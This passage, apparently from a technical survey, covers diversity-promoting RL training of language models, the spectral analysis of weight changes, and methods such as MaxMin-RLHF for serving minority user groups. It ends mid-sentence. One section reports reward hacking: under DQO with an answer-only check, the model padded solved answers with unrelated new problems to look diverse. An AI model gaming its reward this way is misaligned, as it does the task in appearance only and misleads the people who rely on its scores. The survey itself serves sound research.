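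A developer can't simply add the determinant to every response's reward in GRPO. All the rewards would rise by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean would remove the bonus. Each response needs its own credit. One way to get it is to divide the determinant of the whole set by the determinant without that response:

creditᵢ = det(all responses) / det(all responses except i)

In the second set, removing one near-copy leaves two responses with a similarity of 0.1 and a determinant of 0.99, so each near-copy's credit is 0.0965/0.99, or about 0.10. Removing the third response leaves the two near-copies, with a determinant of 0.0975, so the third response's credit is 0.0965/0.0975, or about 0.99. Geometrically, a response's credit is the share of its squared length that points in a direction the others don't cover.

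### Diversity Quality Optimization

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, build a training objective on the determinant. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), samples k responses to a prompt, computes their similarity matrix L with a small text encoder, and maximises

E[Σ r(yᵢ) + α · log det(L)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

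The weight α controls how much variety counts. When α equals β, the best distribution over sets is a determinantal point process in which each response is represented by a vector, and a higher reward makes the vector longer. This distribution favors sets whose vectors are long and point in different directions.

A language model can't reach this ideal because it draws its responses independently. If there are two good answers with nothing in common, the determinantal process always returns both, but a policy that gives each a 50% chance returns the same answer twice half the time.

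Independent sampling also makes the objective's expected value minus infinity for every policy. A model always has some chance of producing the same response twice, which makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Chen and colleagues found that near-zero determinants made training unstable in practice.

Their main safeguard adds the identity matrix to L, which raises every eigenvalue by 1. The score log det(L + I) is never negative, and for the two sets in the table it is 2.07 and 1.82. Without the identity matrix, the scores would be −0.03 and −2.34, so the safeguard reduces the penalty for a near-copy from 2.31 to 0.25.

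The second safeguard gives each response a separate credit, the logarithm of the ratio above with the identity matrix added. This reduces the noise in the update without changing its average. In the second set, each near-copy gets 0.44 and the third response gets 0.69, which is the highest credit possible for any group size. (Chen and colleagues prove a looser limit that grows slowly with k.)

Chen and colleagues tested the determinant by training a model to recommend a city and sampling 100 recommendations under each method. After GRPO, 97 were for Tokyo. With average pairwise distance as the diversity score, 85 were for New Orleans or Asheville, as expected, since two distant clusters can score well on that measure. With the determinant, the model named 11 cities, and 45 of the recommendations were for Budapest. The chance that two recommendations differ was 6% after GRPO, 62% with pairwise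 distance and 71% with the determinant, so most of the gain came from rewarding diversity at all rather than from using the determinant.

The main experiments, including those on mathematics, used a learned reward model. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly, a set of general instructions. DQO used four responses per prompt and α = 1. The last two columns give reward-model scores for a single response and for the best of ten.

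| Training | Wording (distinct-4) | One response | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely responses | 0.70 | 5.86 | 8.50 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |

The evidence for DQO's lead in quality is weaker than the evidence for its gain in variety. The paper reports single-response scores of both 5.92 and 6.56 for the same DQO setting, and this difference is more than twice DQO's lead over PPO. The test scores also came from the reward model used in training. To assess variety, people compared four responses from DQO with four from the ordinary model for each of 18 prompts. They rated DQO's set as more diverse for 17 prompts and equally diverse for the other.

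The size of the safeguard, a multiple of the identity matrix, strongly affects both variety and scores. When Chen and colleagues added a tenth of the identity matrix, distinct-4 rose to 0.96, but the score for one response fell from 6.56 to 3.44. Adding half of the matrix gave more variety and slightly higher scores than adding all of it.

On GSM8K, DQO had a higher pass@10 than GRPO (91.2% vs. 87.9%) but a slightly lower pass@1 (76.3% vs. 76.8%). The entropy bonus did a little better than DQO on both, though DQO with a larger α overtook it. These gains don't show that the model learned more approaches. In Lee and colleagues' tests, described earlier, DQO did not clearly increase the number of approaches over GRPO.

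DQO worked with a learned reward but failed with an automatic check, which is the opposite of the pattern seen with many other methods. The automatic check scored only the final answer, so the policy solved the problem and then added unrelated text, which made its response look different. For example, after working out how many coins someone had, it began a new problem about the last digits of powers of five. Chen and colleagues tried weighting the diversity score by the response's similarity to the prompt, but the policy then appended problems on related subjects. The reward model prevented these additions because it scored the whole response.

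### Determinantal credit for agents

*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer define what counts as different, whereas DQO leaves this to the text encoder. The paper studies agents, which are language models that complete a task through a series of actions. The developer chooses a *descriptor* that summarises each attempt, such as the share of moves that led to each location. With this descriptor, two attempts differ if the agent went to different places, regardless of how it worded its reasoning.

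Their method, Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization (TJPO), gives each attempt the determinant ratio from the three-response example as its credit. It standardises the credits within the group, multiplies them by a weight λ and adds them to the advantages from GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken from the same situation.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, at λ = 0.3. The variety scores are 1,000 times the nth root of the determinant for n successful attempts at a task.

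| Training | Success | Variety of actions | Variety of locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 91.6% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| TJPO, rewarding varied actions | 91.6% | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| TJPO, rewarding varied locations | 87.8% | 3.1 | 7.9 |

Rewarding varied actions more than doubled both scores with no loss of success, though each row comes from a single training run.

It is doubtful how much of this came from the determinant. Fu and colleagues compute similarity as exp(−d²/10), where d is the distance between two descriptors. A descriptor is a list of shares that add up to 1, so d² can't exceed 2, and even attempts that visit entirely different places have a similarity of at least 0.82. This makes the determinant for a group of eight attempts tiny. When it falls to 10⁻¹⁰ or lower, TJPO switches to average pairwise dissimilarity. For eight successful attempts, that limit corresponds to a score of 56 in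 the table, seven times the highest average. Unless attempts were far more varied during training than in the test, the determinantal version mostly relied on average pairwise dissimilarity.

Standardising the credits can exaggerate small differences, as it does for reward-model scores. Suppose three attempts have similarities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.12. Their credits are 0.978, 0.978 and 0.982, which standardise to −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. Two near-copies and a distinct third response give the same standardised values, so a negligible difference can move the policy as much as outright duplication.

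TJPO also gives diversity credit to failed attempts. When every attempt in a group fails, this credit becomes the main signal and reinforces the most unusual failure. This might help the agent find a new route, but it might equally teach the agent to wander.

Fu and colleagues also tested a version that uses pairwise distance directly. On 15 household tasks with at least two verified solutions, they told the agent to avoid certain locations. It succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 77% for GiGPO. This shows that varied strategies can help an agent meet a stated constraint, but the reward was task success, and the experiment did not test what people prefer.

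### How concentrated a weight change is

Most of a network's parameters are in large matrices. A matrix's *weight change* is its value after training minus its value before training. A singular value decomposition breaks this change into a sum of parts. Each part maps one input pattern to one output pattern, and its singular value gives its strength. If the singular values are 5, 2 and 1, the first part accounts for 25/(25 + 4 + 1), or 83%, of the change's squared size. A change with only one part has *rank 1*.

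Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, examine how the choice of advantages affects this concentration. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems with pass-or-fail rewards. One of their variants of GRPO divides the advantages of failures by a number δ. The update pushes successes up as hard as it pushes failures down when δ = 1, and pushes failures down twice as hard when δ = 0.5. NGRPO, described in the previous section, also pushes failures down harder than it pushes successes up.

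The next table describes the 7-billion-parameter model's *output layer*, which turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token.

| | Balanced advantages | Biased towards failures |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer's share of the whole weight change | under 10% | about 90% |
| Largest singular value divided by the second | 3.6–4.0 | 7.0–8.5 |
| Share of the output layer's change in one part | about 60% | 78–96% |

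Decugis and colleagues attribute the difference to how the tokens' contributions to this layer's update add up. Each contribution is the product of two vectors: the network's internal state at that token and the changes to make to the scores. The token's advantage determines the contribution's size and sign. Correct programs produce similar internal states, so their contributions reinforce one another in several directions. Failures vary much more, so most of their contributions cancel out, leaving the direction they share, which suppresses tokens that don't belong in code. From about step 600, successive updates in the failure-biased runs pointed in almost the same direction.

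These runs learned quickly at first, and the policy's entropy stayed high. Later, their reward declined, pass@100 fell and ordinary GRPO caught up. High entropy therefore didn't protect the model's ability to find a solution within 100 attempts.

The paper's remedy, Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy (FADE), adjusts the balance during training, starting with balanced advantages and extra weight on hard problems. When entropy falls below a target, FADE sets δ to 1 minus the shortfall, with a minimum of 0.3, so a shortfall of 0.3 makes failures count about 1.4 times as much. The target also affects the model's weights. The largest part made up 54%, 88% and 91% of the output layer's change by the end of runs with targets of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.3, respectively. Decugis and colleagues report that FADE gave the best combination of accuracy and pass@k among the methods they compared.

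### What happens to the main directions

A weight change can also be judged by its effect on the original matrix. The matrix influences its output most through the directions with the largest singular values. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far training rotated these directions. RLVR hardly moved them and left the singular values nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the directions much further, even in a comparison where both methods reached similar accuracy in mathematics.

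RLVR also left more of the stored weights unchanged, between 36% and 92%, compared with 0.6–19% for supervised fine-tuning. Part of this is due to rounding, because the usual number format can't record very small changes. But the weights that did change were mostly not the ones that matter most for the main directions. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the weights that matter most, learning slowed. Training only the other weights and the smallest ones, about 70% of the total, worked nearly as well as training everything.

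They attribute this pattern to small steps. Clipping or a KL penalty limits each update, and a standard theorem limits how far a small change can rotate a matrix:

sin(angle) ≤ size of the change / gap between neighbouring singular values

If the gap is 2 and the change has a largest singular value of 0.1, the main directions rotate by at most 2.9 degrees. This limit applies to one update, but a training run contains hundreds or thousands, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem. Zhu and colleagues also rearranged a layer's weights without changing the network's behaviour. Updates to that layer then no longer fell in the usual places, which suggests that the original weights determine where RLVR makes its changes.

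These results are compatible with the concentrated changes in the FADE experiments. For example, if a matrix has singular values of 10, 5 and 1, and training raises only the last one to 1.5, the whole change lies in one singular component, but the two main directions don't rotate.

### Spreading control across tasks

In *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use eigenvalues to study how a model divides its components among tasks. They scale each component's output slightly and measure how much this changes the log-probability of known correct answers. The results form a *control matrix* C, with one row for each family of tasks (mathematics, code and logic) and one column for each component. Its concentration is the largest eigenvalue of CCᵀ divided by the sum of the eigenvalues. With three families, the concentration is 100% if all families depend on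 the components in the same proportions, and 33% if they depend on the components equally strongly but in unrelated ways.

Training against the largest eigenvalue directly is awkward, because its gradient becomes unstable when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. Tan and colleagues replace it with the *spectral-moment ratio*, the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues' shares:

R = tr(G²) / tr(G)², where G = CCᵀ

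Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. R is 0.665 if the three shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, and 0.333 if they are equal. Computing R requires only matrix multiplication, and the method estimates R's gradient by scaling the components slightly up and down. Lowering R during training added less than 8% to the computation.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with accuracies averaged over the three families. The last column covers the hardest mathematics tests.

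| Training | Concentration | Pass@1 | Pass@k | Pass@k, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 35.9% | 84.7% | 56.6% |
| GRPO | 81.1% | 40.4% | 86.4% | 57.0% |
| GRPO with the new term | 68.9% | 41.7% | 87.5% | 60.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 79.5% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 55.3% |
| GRPO with KL penalty and the new term | 73.4% | 39.5% | 87.6% | 63.4% |

The new term improved every average, and a smaller Llama model also gained in pass@k on every benchmark. But larger falls in concentration did not reliably bring larger gains. With a KL penalty, concentration fell half as much as without one, yet pass@k on the hardest tests rose more than twice as much. Lowering concentration further, to a target of 55%, made both pass@1 and pass@k worse.

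The control matrix also describes differences between tasks. A model could use separate components for mathematics and code and still solve every mathematics problem the same way. Tan and colleagues report pass@k, which doesn't measure how many different correct solutions the model found.

### Whether the weights predict varied answers

A very small change in the weights can nearly eliminate an answer. Suppose the next token decides between two answers, each with a probability of 50%, and the internal state consists of 4,096 numbers, each either 1 or −1. Changing each of one token's 4,096 output weights by 0.001 in the right direction raises its score by 4.1 and its probability from 50% to 98%. This change could easily leave the layer's main directions almost unchanged, so responses may have become less varied even when those directions have barely moved.

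Concentration isn't a reliable guide either. In the FADE experiments, weight changes gradually became less concentrated both in balanced training and in training biased towards successes. But the bias towards successes also made entropy collapse, because the correct solutions were few and similar. The highest pass@100 came from methods that focused on hard problems, which is a separate choice from the balance between successes and failures.

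Some evidence suggests that a larger rotation goes with a larger loss of variety. Supervised fine-tuning rotates the main directions more than RLVR does, and in the study of Olmo 3 it also removed much more variety. But the two results come from different models, and the loss in Olmo probably depended on what the training examples contained. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare rotation with the diversity of responses.

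Almost none of the work on weights uses human feedback. Zhu et al. report the same small rotations for RLHF, but the two models they label RLHF learned from fixed preference pairs, one through DPO and the other through a similar method called SimPO. Neither model generated responses for a reward model to score during training. Decugis et al. and Tan et al. used only automatic checks.

The concentration that Decugis and colleagues found may not carry over to ordinary GRPO with a reward model. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each response group, so the total upward push equals the total downward push, as in the study's balanced runs. Adding an imaginary perfect response or an extra penalty for low scores would break that balance.

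## Keeping minority preferences in the update

A policy can give varied responses that all suit the same people, as in the earlier pay-rise example. If 80% of users like long, detailed answers and 20% want two sentences, a policy that gives eight different page-long answers scores well on measures of variety but serves only the first group. DARLING's shop recommendations had the same problem because each included an unwanted justification.

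Diversity rewards can work against a minority. DARLING, DivPO and MARA all use a reward model's scores to determine which unusual responses are good. A reward model trained mostly on the preferences of people who like long answers gives short ones low scores. These methods then treat short answers as bad, when they are rare answers that the minority considers good.

A policy can sometimes serve every user group without varying its responses. If one group wants positive film reviews and another wants short ones, a short positive review suits both. Protecting minority preferences therefore starts with deciding whose preferences the reward should represent.

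### What a pooled reward model learns

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns an average of the user groups' preferences, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplied. If one group supplies 80% of the data and chooses response A in 90% of comparisons, while the other group chooses it in 10%, the reward model learns a 74% preference for A, which is wrong for both groups. The policy update can then magnify the error, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out and the earlier derivation of preference collapse showed.

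Chakraborty and colleagues tested the averaging with two user groups simulated by GPT-4. With equal numbers of users, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the second group's with 70.4%. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 48.8%. At a ratio of ten to one, it was 42.0%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the majority was 71.6%.

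*MaxMin-RLHF* also presents what it calls an impossibility result, which gives a minimum *alignment gap* for RLHF with a single reward model. A user group's alignment gap is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for that group alone. The minimum grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. Policies trained in other ways can have a gap too. When two groups want different answers to the same prompt, no policy that treats them alike can be the best one for both, even if it is trained with the paper's own remedy.

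### Raising the lowest reward

The remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, uses a separate reward model r_u for each user group u and looks for the policy that maximises

min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, the algorithm finds the user group with the lowest expected reward and makes a PPO update using that group's reward model. If another group then has the lowest expected reward, the next update uses that group's model instead.

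The developer must choose the number of groups and know which annotator made each comparison, but doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on its annotators' comparisons, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In the tests with simulated users, every annotator was in the right group after four rounds.

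In the coffee-and-tea example, suppose each drinker gets a reward of 1 for the preferred drink and 0 for the other. If the policy suggests coffee with probability q, coffee drinkers get an average reward of q and tea drinkers get 1 − q. The lower of the two is highest at q = 0.5, so with an even reference policy, MaxMin suggests each drink half the time, whether tea drinkers are 40% of users or 1%. Preference matching would suggest tea 40% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second.

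MaxMin can also make responses less varied. Suppose a third drink gives everyone a reward of 0.6, and the reference policy suggests all three drinks equally often. At β = 0.01, the best policy suggests the third drink more than 99.9% of the time, because alternating between coffee and tea gives each user group an average of only 0.5.

The first experiment used preferences that a single response could satisfy. GPT-2, a small early language model, wrote film reviews for a simulated population in which a majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones.

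The second experiment trained Tulu2-7B, an open chat model, for three pairs of simulated user groups with different preferences. For 50 prompts, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. The table gives win rates averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | First user group | Second user group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
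| One reward model, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |

MaxMin's 12-point lead over the 10:1 model is misleading because MaxMin's reward models learned from equal numbers of users in each group. The fair comparison is with the first row, where MaxMin leads by about one point for the first group and about four points, or two answers on 50 prompts, for the second.

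### Comparing one group's reward with another's

MaxMin requires knowing which user group is worst off, but Bradley–Terry scores can't show this because their zero point is arbitrary. If tea drinkers' scores all happen to be 10 points higher, coffee drinkers always have the lower reward, so a policy trained with MaxMin suggests coffee almost every time. A developer can remove this arbitrary constant by subtracting each group's average score for the reference policy's responses. The size of the scores still depends on how consistently a group's members choose, so a one-point gain may not mean the same thing for two groups.

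Group Robust Preference Optimization avoids the arbitrary constant by working with differences between scores. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, build it on DPO, so it needs no separate reward model. It looks for the policy that minimises the highest loss of any user group g:

max over g of the average of −log σ(β · [log (π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log (π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

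One algorithm for keeping minority preferences in the update gives each user group a weight that grows exponentially with the group's accumulated loss. It averages the loss over the group's comparisons and scales each update from the group by the group's weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have average losses of 0.9 and 0.5, and the weights use a step size of 0.01. The first group has 60% of the weight after 100 rounds and 88% after 500, unless its loss falls. The algorithm also adjusts the updates to compensate for small groups appearing less often in the data.

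Ramesh and colleagues also put the user group's name in the prompt. The policy can then recommend tea to one group and coffee to another, so the groups no longer compete for the same probability. They still compete for influence over the network's shared weights, and the method gives more influence to the group whose preferences the model predicts worst.

However, a high loss may not mean that a group is badly served. If a user group's members split 60/40 on every question, its average loss can't fall below 0.67 no matter how good the policy is, while the loss for a group that splits 95/5 can fall to 0.20. The algorithm would keep moving weight to the more divided group even when the policy had nothing more to learn from it.

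In simulations with 300 comparisons, Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with a simple correction that weights each comparison by the inverse of its user group's size. The correction did nearly as well when the groups differed only in size, but their method did clearly better when the groups also differed in how hard their preferences were to learn.

They then trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For this experiment, they replaced the DPO loss with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which pushes the chosen and rejected answers apart only up to a fixed distance. Compared with ordinary IPO, the robust version improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The two worst-served groups were the second and fifth. If the groups are numbered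 in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so in that case even a large group was badly served.

This experiment preserved each country's majority preference. Its stated aim was to match the share of people choosing each option, but the training pairs always used a country's most popular option as the chosen answer and a random other option as the rejected one. If 55% of Nigerians chose one option and 45% another, the training data could only favour the first.

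Ramesh and colleagues warn that focusing on the worst case may lower average performance, and they offer a setting to balance the two. They expect this focus to help little when user groups supply similar amounts of data and their preferences are equally hard to learn.

### When the worst-off group is also small

MaxMin needs an accurate reward model for the user group that may have supplied the least data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with different minority shares. As the share fell, the reviews suited the minority less. With MaxMin, the two groups' scores came close to parity only when the minority share reached about 20%.

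A reward model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons it is trained on. If a minority supplies 1% of a set of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model is trained on only 100 and has about ten times the error of a model trained on the whole set. MaxMin then optimises for an inaccurate estimate of the minority's preferences.

SharedRep-RLHF lets user groups learn from one another's data. It assumes that the reward depends on a few traits, such as brevity or correctness, which the groups weigh differently:

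r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u

Here φ is the language model's internal description of the prompt and response, the matrix B extracts the traits from it, and w_u holds the weights that user group u gives those traits. B is learned from all the data, and only w_u is specific to the group. The policy then maximises the same kind of minimum as in MaxMin, with a penalty for uncertainty in the rewards.

The paper's theory overstates the benefit. According to one lemma, the error for every user group shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This can't be true of a group that supplied no comparisons, because other people's choices don't show how that group weighs the traits. The actual benefit is that a small group only has to supply enough data to estimate a few weights instead of a whole reward model.

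Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods with preferences they computed from formulas. In the film-review task, the majority valued brevity, and the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the mathematics task, which used GSM8K, both groups gave 20% weight to correctness. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to detailed, Socratic explanation. The policies were GPT-2 for reviews and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics. The table shows the minority's average score.

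| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With true scores instead of learned ones, the MaxMin objective reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, well above what either method achieved with learned scores. SharedRep helped at every minority share on reviews, but on mathematics it helped only up to 10%, and MaxMin was better at 15% and 20%. This may be because borrowing from the majority helps when the minority has little data but hurts once it has enough to train its own reward model. The two groups in the mathematics task shared little besides a preference for correctness.

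But some of the pattern is probably chance. MaxMin did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and SharedRep's mathematics scores declined as the minority supplied more data. The paper's headline gain of up to 20% in win rate comes from the 5% case, where MaxMin did unusually badly. Against the policy trained on true scores, MaxMin won 4.9% of comparisons and SharedRep won 25.3%. These comparisons also cover only the minority, so they don't show what the majority lost.

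### A separate baseline for each preference cluster

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, look for the majority bias in a different place, GRPO's calculation of advantages. They argue that comparing a response only with the others in its response group mixes the rewards of different kinds of users and favours the dominant preference. Their method, Personalized GRPO, keeps a running mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of all past rewards for each preference cluster p, and uses

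A = (r − μ_p) / σ_p

If r_GRPO is the usual GRPO advantage, and μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the current response group, the new advantage splits into two parts:

A = (σ_G / σ_p) · r_GRPO + (μ_G − μ_p) / σ_p

The first part of Personalized GRPO's advantage rescales the usual GRPO advantage. The second raises or lowers the advantage of every response in the group, depending on whether the group did better than the cluster normally does. Suppose a cluster's past rewards have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.46, and a group of four responses gets rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.58 and the failure −1.73, while Personalized GRPO gives them +1.53 and −0.65.

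However, the diagnosis doesn't fit the paper's own algorithm. Each prompt comes with one user's preference, and the policy generates the whole response group for that user, so GRPO compares a tea drinker's responses only with other responses for the same tea drinker. Coffee drinkers' rewards don't enter the mean, so they can't skew it toward a majority preference. Preferences would mix only if different users scored responses within the same group.

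Neither part of the decomposition contains the number of users in a cluster. The second part also has almost no effect on the average update, because subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the sampled response changes only the noise. Personalized GRPO therefore differs from GRPO mainly in its divisor. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards for one prompt, which gives extra weight to prompts where nearly every response succeeds or nearly every one fails. Personalized GRPO divides by the spread of rewards for the whole cluster, so prompts within a cluster count more equally.

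Wang and colleagues give an example of unequal treatment, but the inequality depends on how often a user group's responses pass, not on the group's size. For groups with pass rates of 90%, 10% and 50%, the average magnitude of a GRPO advantage is 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00, respectively. They state that their method corrects this, but in the example each cluster's historical mean and standard deviation equal those GRPO estimates from the response group, so the average magnitudes are unchanged.

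A majority can still dominate in other ways that Personalized GRPO does not address. A cluster that supplies 5% of the prompts accounts for about 5% of the updates under either method, and updates for the majority also change the weights that produce the minority's answers. In RLHF, a pooled reward model may already favour the majority before policy training begins.

Personalized GRPO improved accuracy in the main test, which used MovieLens-1M, a record of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users. Given a user's profile and viewing history, the policy had to pick the film the user watched next from four options. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 65.77% for Personalized GRPO and 63.79% for GRPO. In a separate comparison with the same model and dataset, the accuracies were higher, at 75.66% and 71.90% respectively, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. The next table shows results from that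 comparison and related tests. Its last column is the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served clusters.

| Training | Accuracy | Gap between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Personalized GRPO, one cluster for everyone | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| Personalized GRPO, ten clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| Personalized GRPO, twenty clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| Personalized GRPO, fifty clusters | 74.1% | 26.9 points |
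| Personalized GRPO, random clusters | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

Using one running baseline for everyone accounts for about one point of the accuracy gain, and using meaningful clusters adds nearly three more. This is probably because a cluster's past rewards predict the next reward better than a global average does, which makes the updates less noisy. As with the running baselines described earlier, the policy can also learn from groups of responses that all receive the same reward, which may be common when the answer is a single letter.

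The evidence that user groups are treated more equally is weaker. Ten clusters left a slightly larger gap than one cluster did. Wang and colleagues expect random clusters to behave like a single cluster, but the gaps were 18.4 and 10.1 points respectively, so this measure may vary too much between runs to support fine distinctions. In the same comparison, Variational Preference Learning, which infers a hidden preference for each user, reached 75.3% accuracy with a gap of 23.2 points, so a method can raise average accuracy while serving some users much worse than others.

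The clusters in the film test were based on age, gender and occupation, and the results don't separate large clusters from small ones. Another test used reviews by seven invented music fans, each with a favourite genre and a writing style. Personalized GRPO produced text closer to the reference reviews than GRPO did, but every fan supplied 400 reviews, so none was in the minority. All of the rewards came from automatic checks on the chosen film and the output format or from automatic measures of similarity to a reference text, not from a model of human preferences.

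### Serving users on average

Under MaxMin and similar methods, a low reward for one user group is a failure even if everyone else is happy. Other theorists study whether RLHF at least serves users well on average. They measure *distortion*, the best achievable average usefulness divided by the average usefulness of the trained policy. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that the policy provides half of what was possible. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the measure in voting theory in 2006.

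RLHF can fail this test because comparisons reveal which response people prefer more clearly than how much they care. Suppose 60% of users value coffee at 1 and tea at 0.9, and the other 40% value coffee at 0 and tea at 1. Tea is better on average, at 0.94 against 0.60. Each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a number s controls how reliably the more valuable drink wins:

P(coffee preferred) = σ(s · (value of coffee − value of tea))

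At s = 10, coffee drinkers, who are the majority, choose coffee only 73% of the time because their preference for it is weak. Coffee wins 44% of all comparisons, so RLHF favours tea. At s = 50, coffee drinkers choose coffee 99% of the time, which makes it harder to see how weak their preference is, and coffee wins 60% of comparisons. With a small KL penalty, RLHF then nearly always suggests coffee, and the distortion is about 1.57.

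Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, found that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with s. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced this growth to a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference policy produces. When RLHF uses *reward clipping*, which keeps the learned reward within fixed limits, they found that the distortion in a representative case grows in proportion to s · B, where B bounds the logarithm of the mismatch. B is 2.3 if some responses are 10 times as common in one source as in the other, and 6.9 if they are 1,000 times as common, so a hundredfold increase in the mismatch only triples B.

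With no mismatch, the distortion grows at most in proportion to s, and Oko and colleagues prove that this is the best possible up to a constant factor. In their plain-language summary, they describe such a model as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. The theorem in the abstract is weaker than this description, because a factor proportional to s can be large when people choose reliably. The theorem is also a reason to collect comparisons of the reference policy's own responses instead of reusing comparisons of another model's.

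This result doesn't contradict the case for MaxMin, because it concerns average utility, while MaxMin aims to help the worst-off group. Suppose 99% of users want coffee, 1% want tea, and each user gets 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one. A policy that always suggests coffee has an average of 0.99 and a distortion of 1, but tea drinkers always get 0. MaxMin's even split raises tea drinkers to 0.5, but the average falls to 0.5 and the distortion rises to 1.98. Depending on the goal, the right outcome can be preference collapse or a policy that is half as useful to 99% of users.

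### Who needs to know the user groups

The conflict between the two goals largely disappears if the policy has information about who is asking. It can then suggest coffee to one person and tea to another, which is best both on average and for the worst-off group. The methods differ in how much of this information they need.

| Method | Goal | User group labels in training | User information in the prompt |
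|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Highest reward for the worst-off group | Not needed if the data identify each annotator | No |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Highest reward for the worst-off group | Yes, or clusters found as in MaxMin | No |
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Lowest loss for the worst-off group | Yes | Yes |
| Personalized GRPO | Reward relative to the cluster's history | Yes, or clusters found from user data | Yes |
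| RLHF with clipped rewards | Average usefulness | No | No |

Cluster labels don't have to be perfect. When Wang and colleagues replaced half of them with random ones, accuracy on the film task fell only from 75.7% to 74.3%. Choosing the wrong categories is a more serious problem, because every method in the table treats a user group as if its members agreed. If tea drinkers form 10% of every age group, clustering by age won't protect them, because they will be a minority in each cluster. MaxMin, which clusters annotators by their choices, could find them, but only if each annotator compares enough drinks to reveal the pattern.

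Labels in the prompt also carry risks for users. Wang and colleagues warn that personalised answers may increasingly reflect what people already believe, and that someone near the boundary between two clusters may get poor answers from both. They recommend letting users see which cluster they are in, change it, or opt out.

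## Whether helpfulness holds across user groups

Researchers tested most of the methods in the previous section on simulated or clustered users. Whether real user groups find a model equally helpful involves three separate questions: whether groups prefer different models, whether one model gives some groups better answers than others, and whether training on one group's feedback changes the answers that everyone else gets. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For instance, older and younger people could rank all models in the same order even if older people found every model less useful.

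### Which models each group prefers

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, measured preferences with a framework called HUMAINE. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to compare 28 models. The sample covered 22 strata, such as Hispanic Americans and British people aged 55 and over. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three turns, the participant picked the better model, or declared a tie, on four qualities and overall.

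To turn these choices into rankings, Petrova and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. When a person compares models i and j, the advantage of model i is

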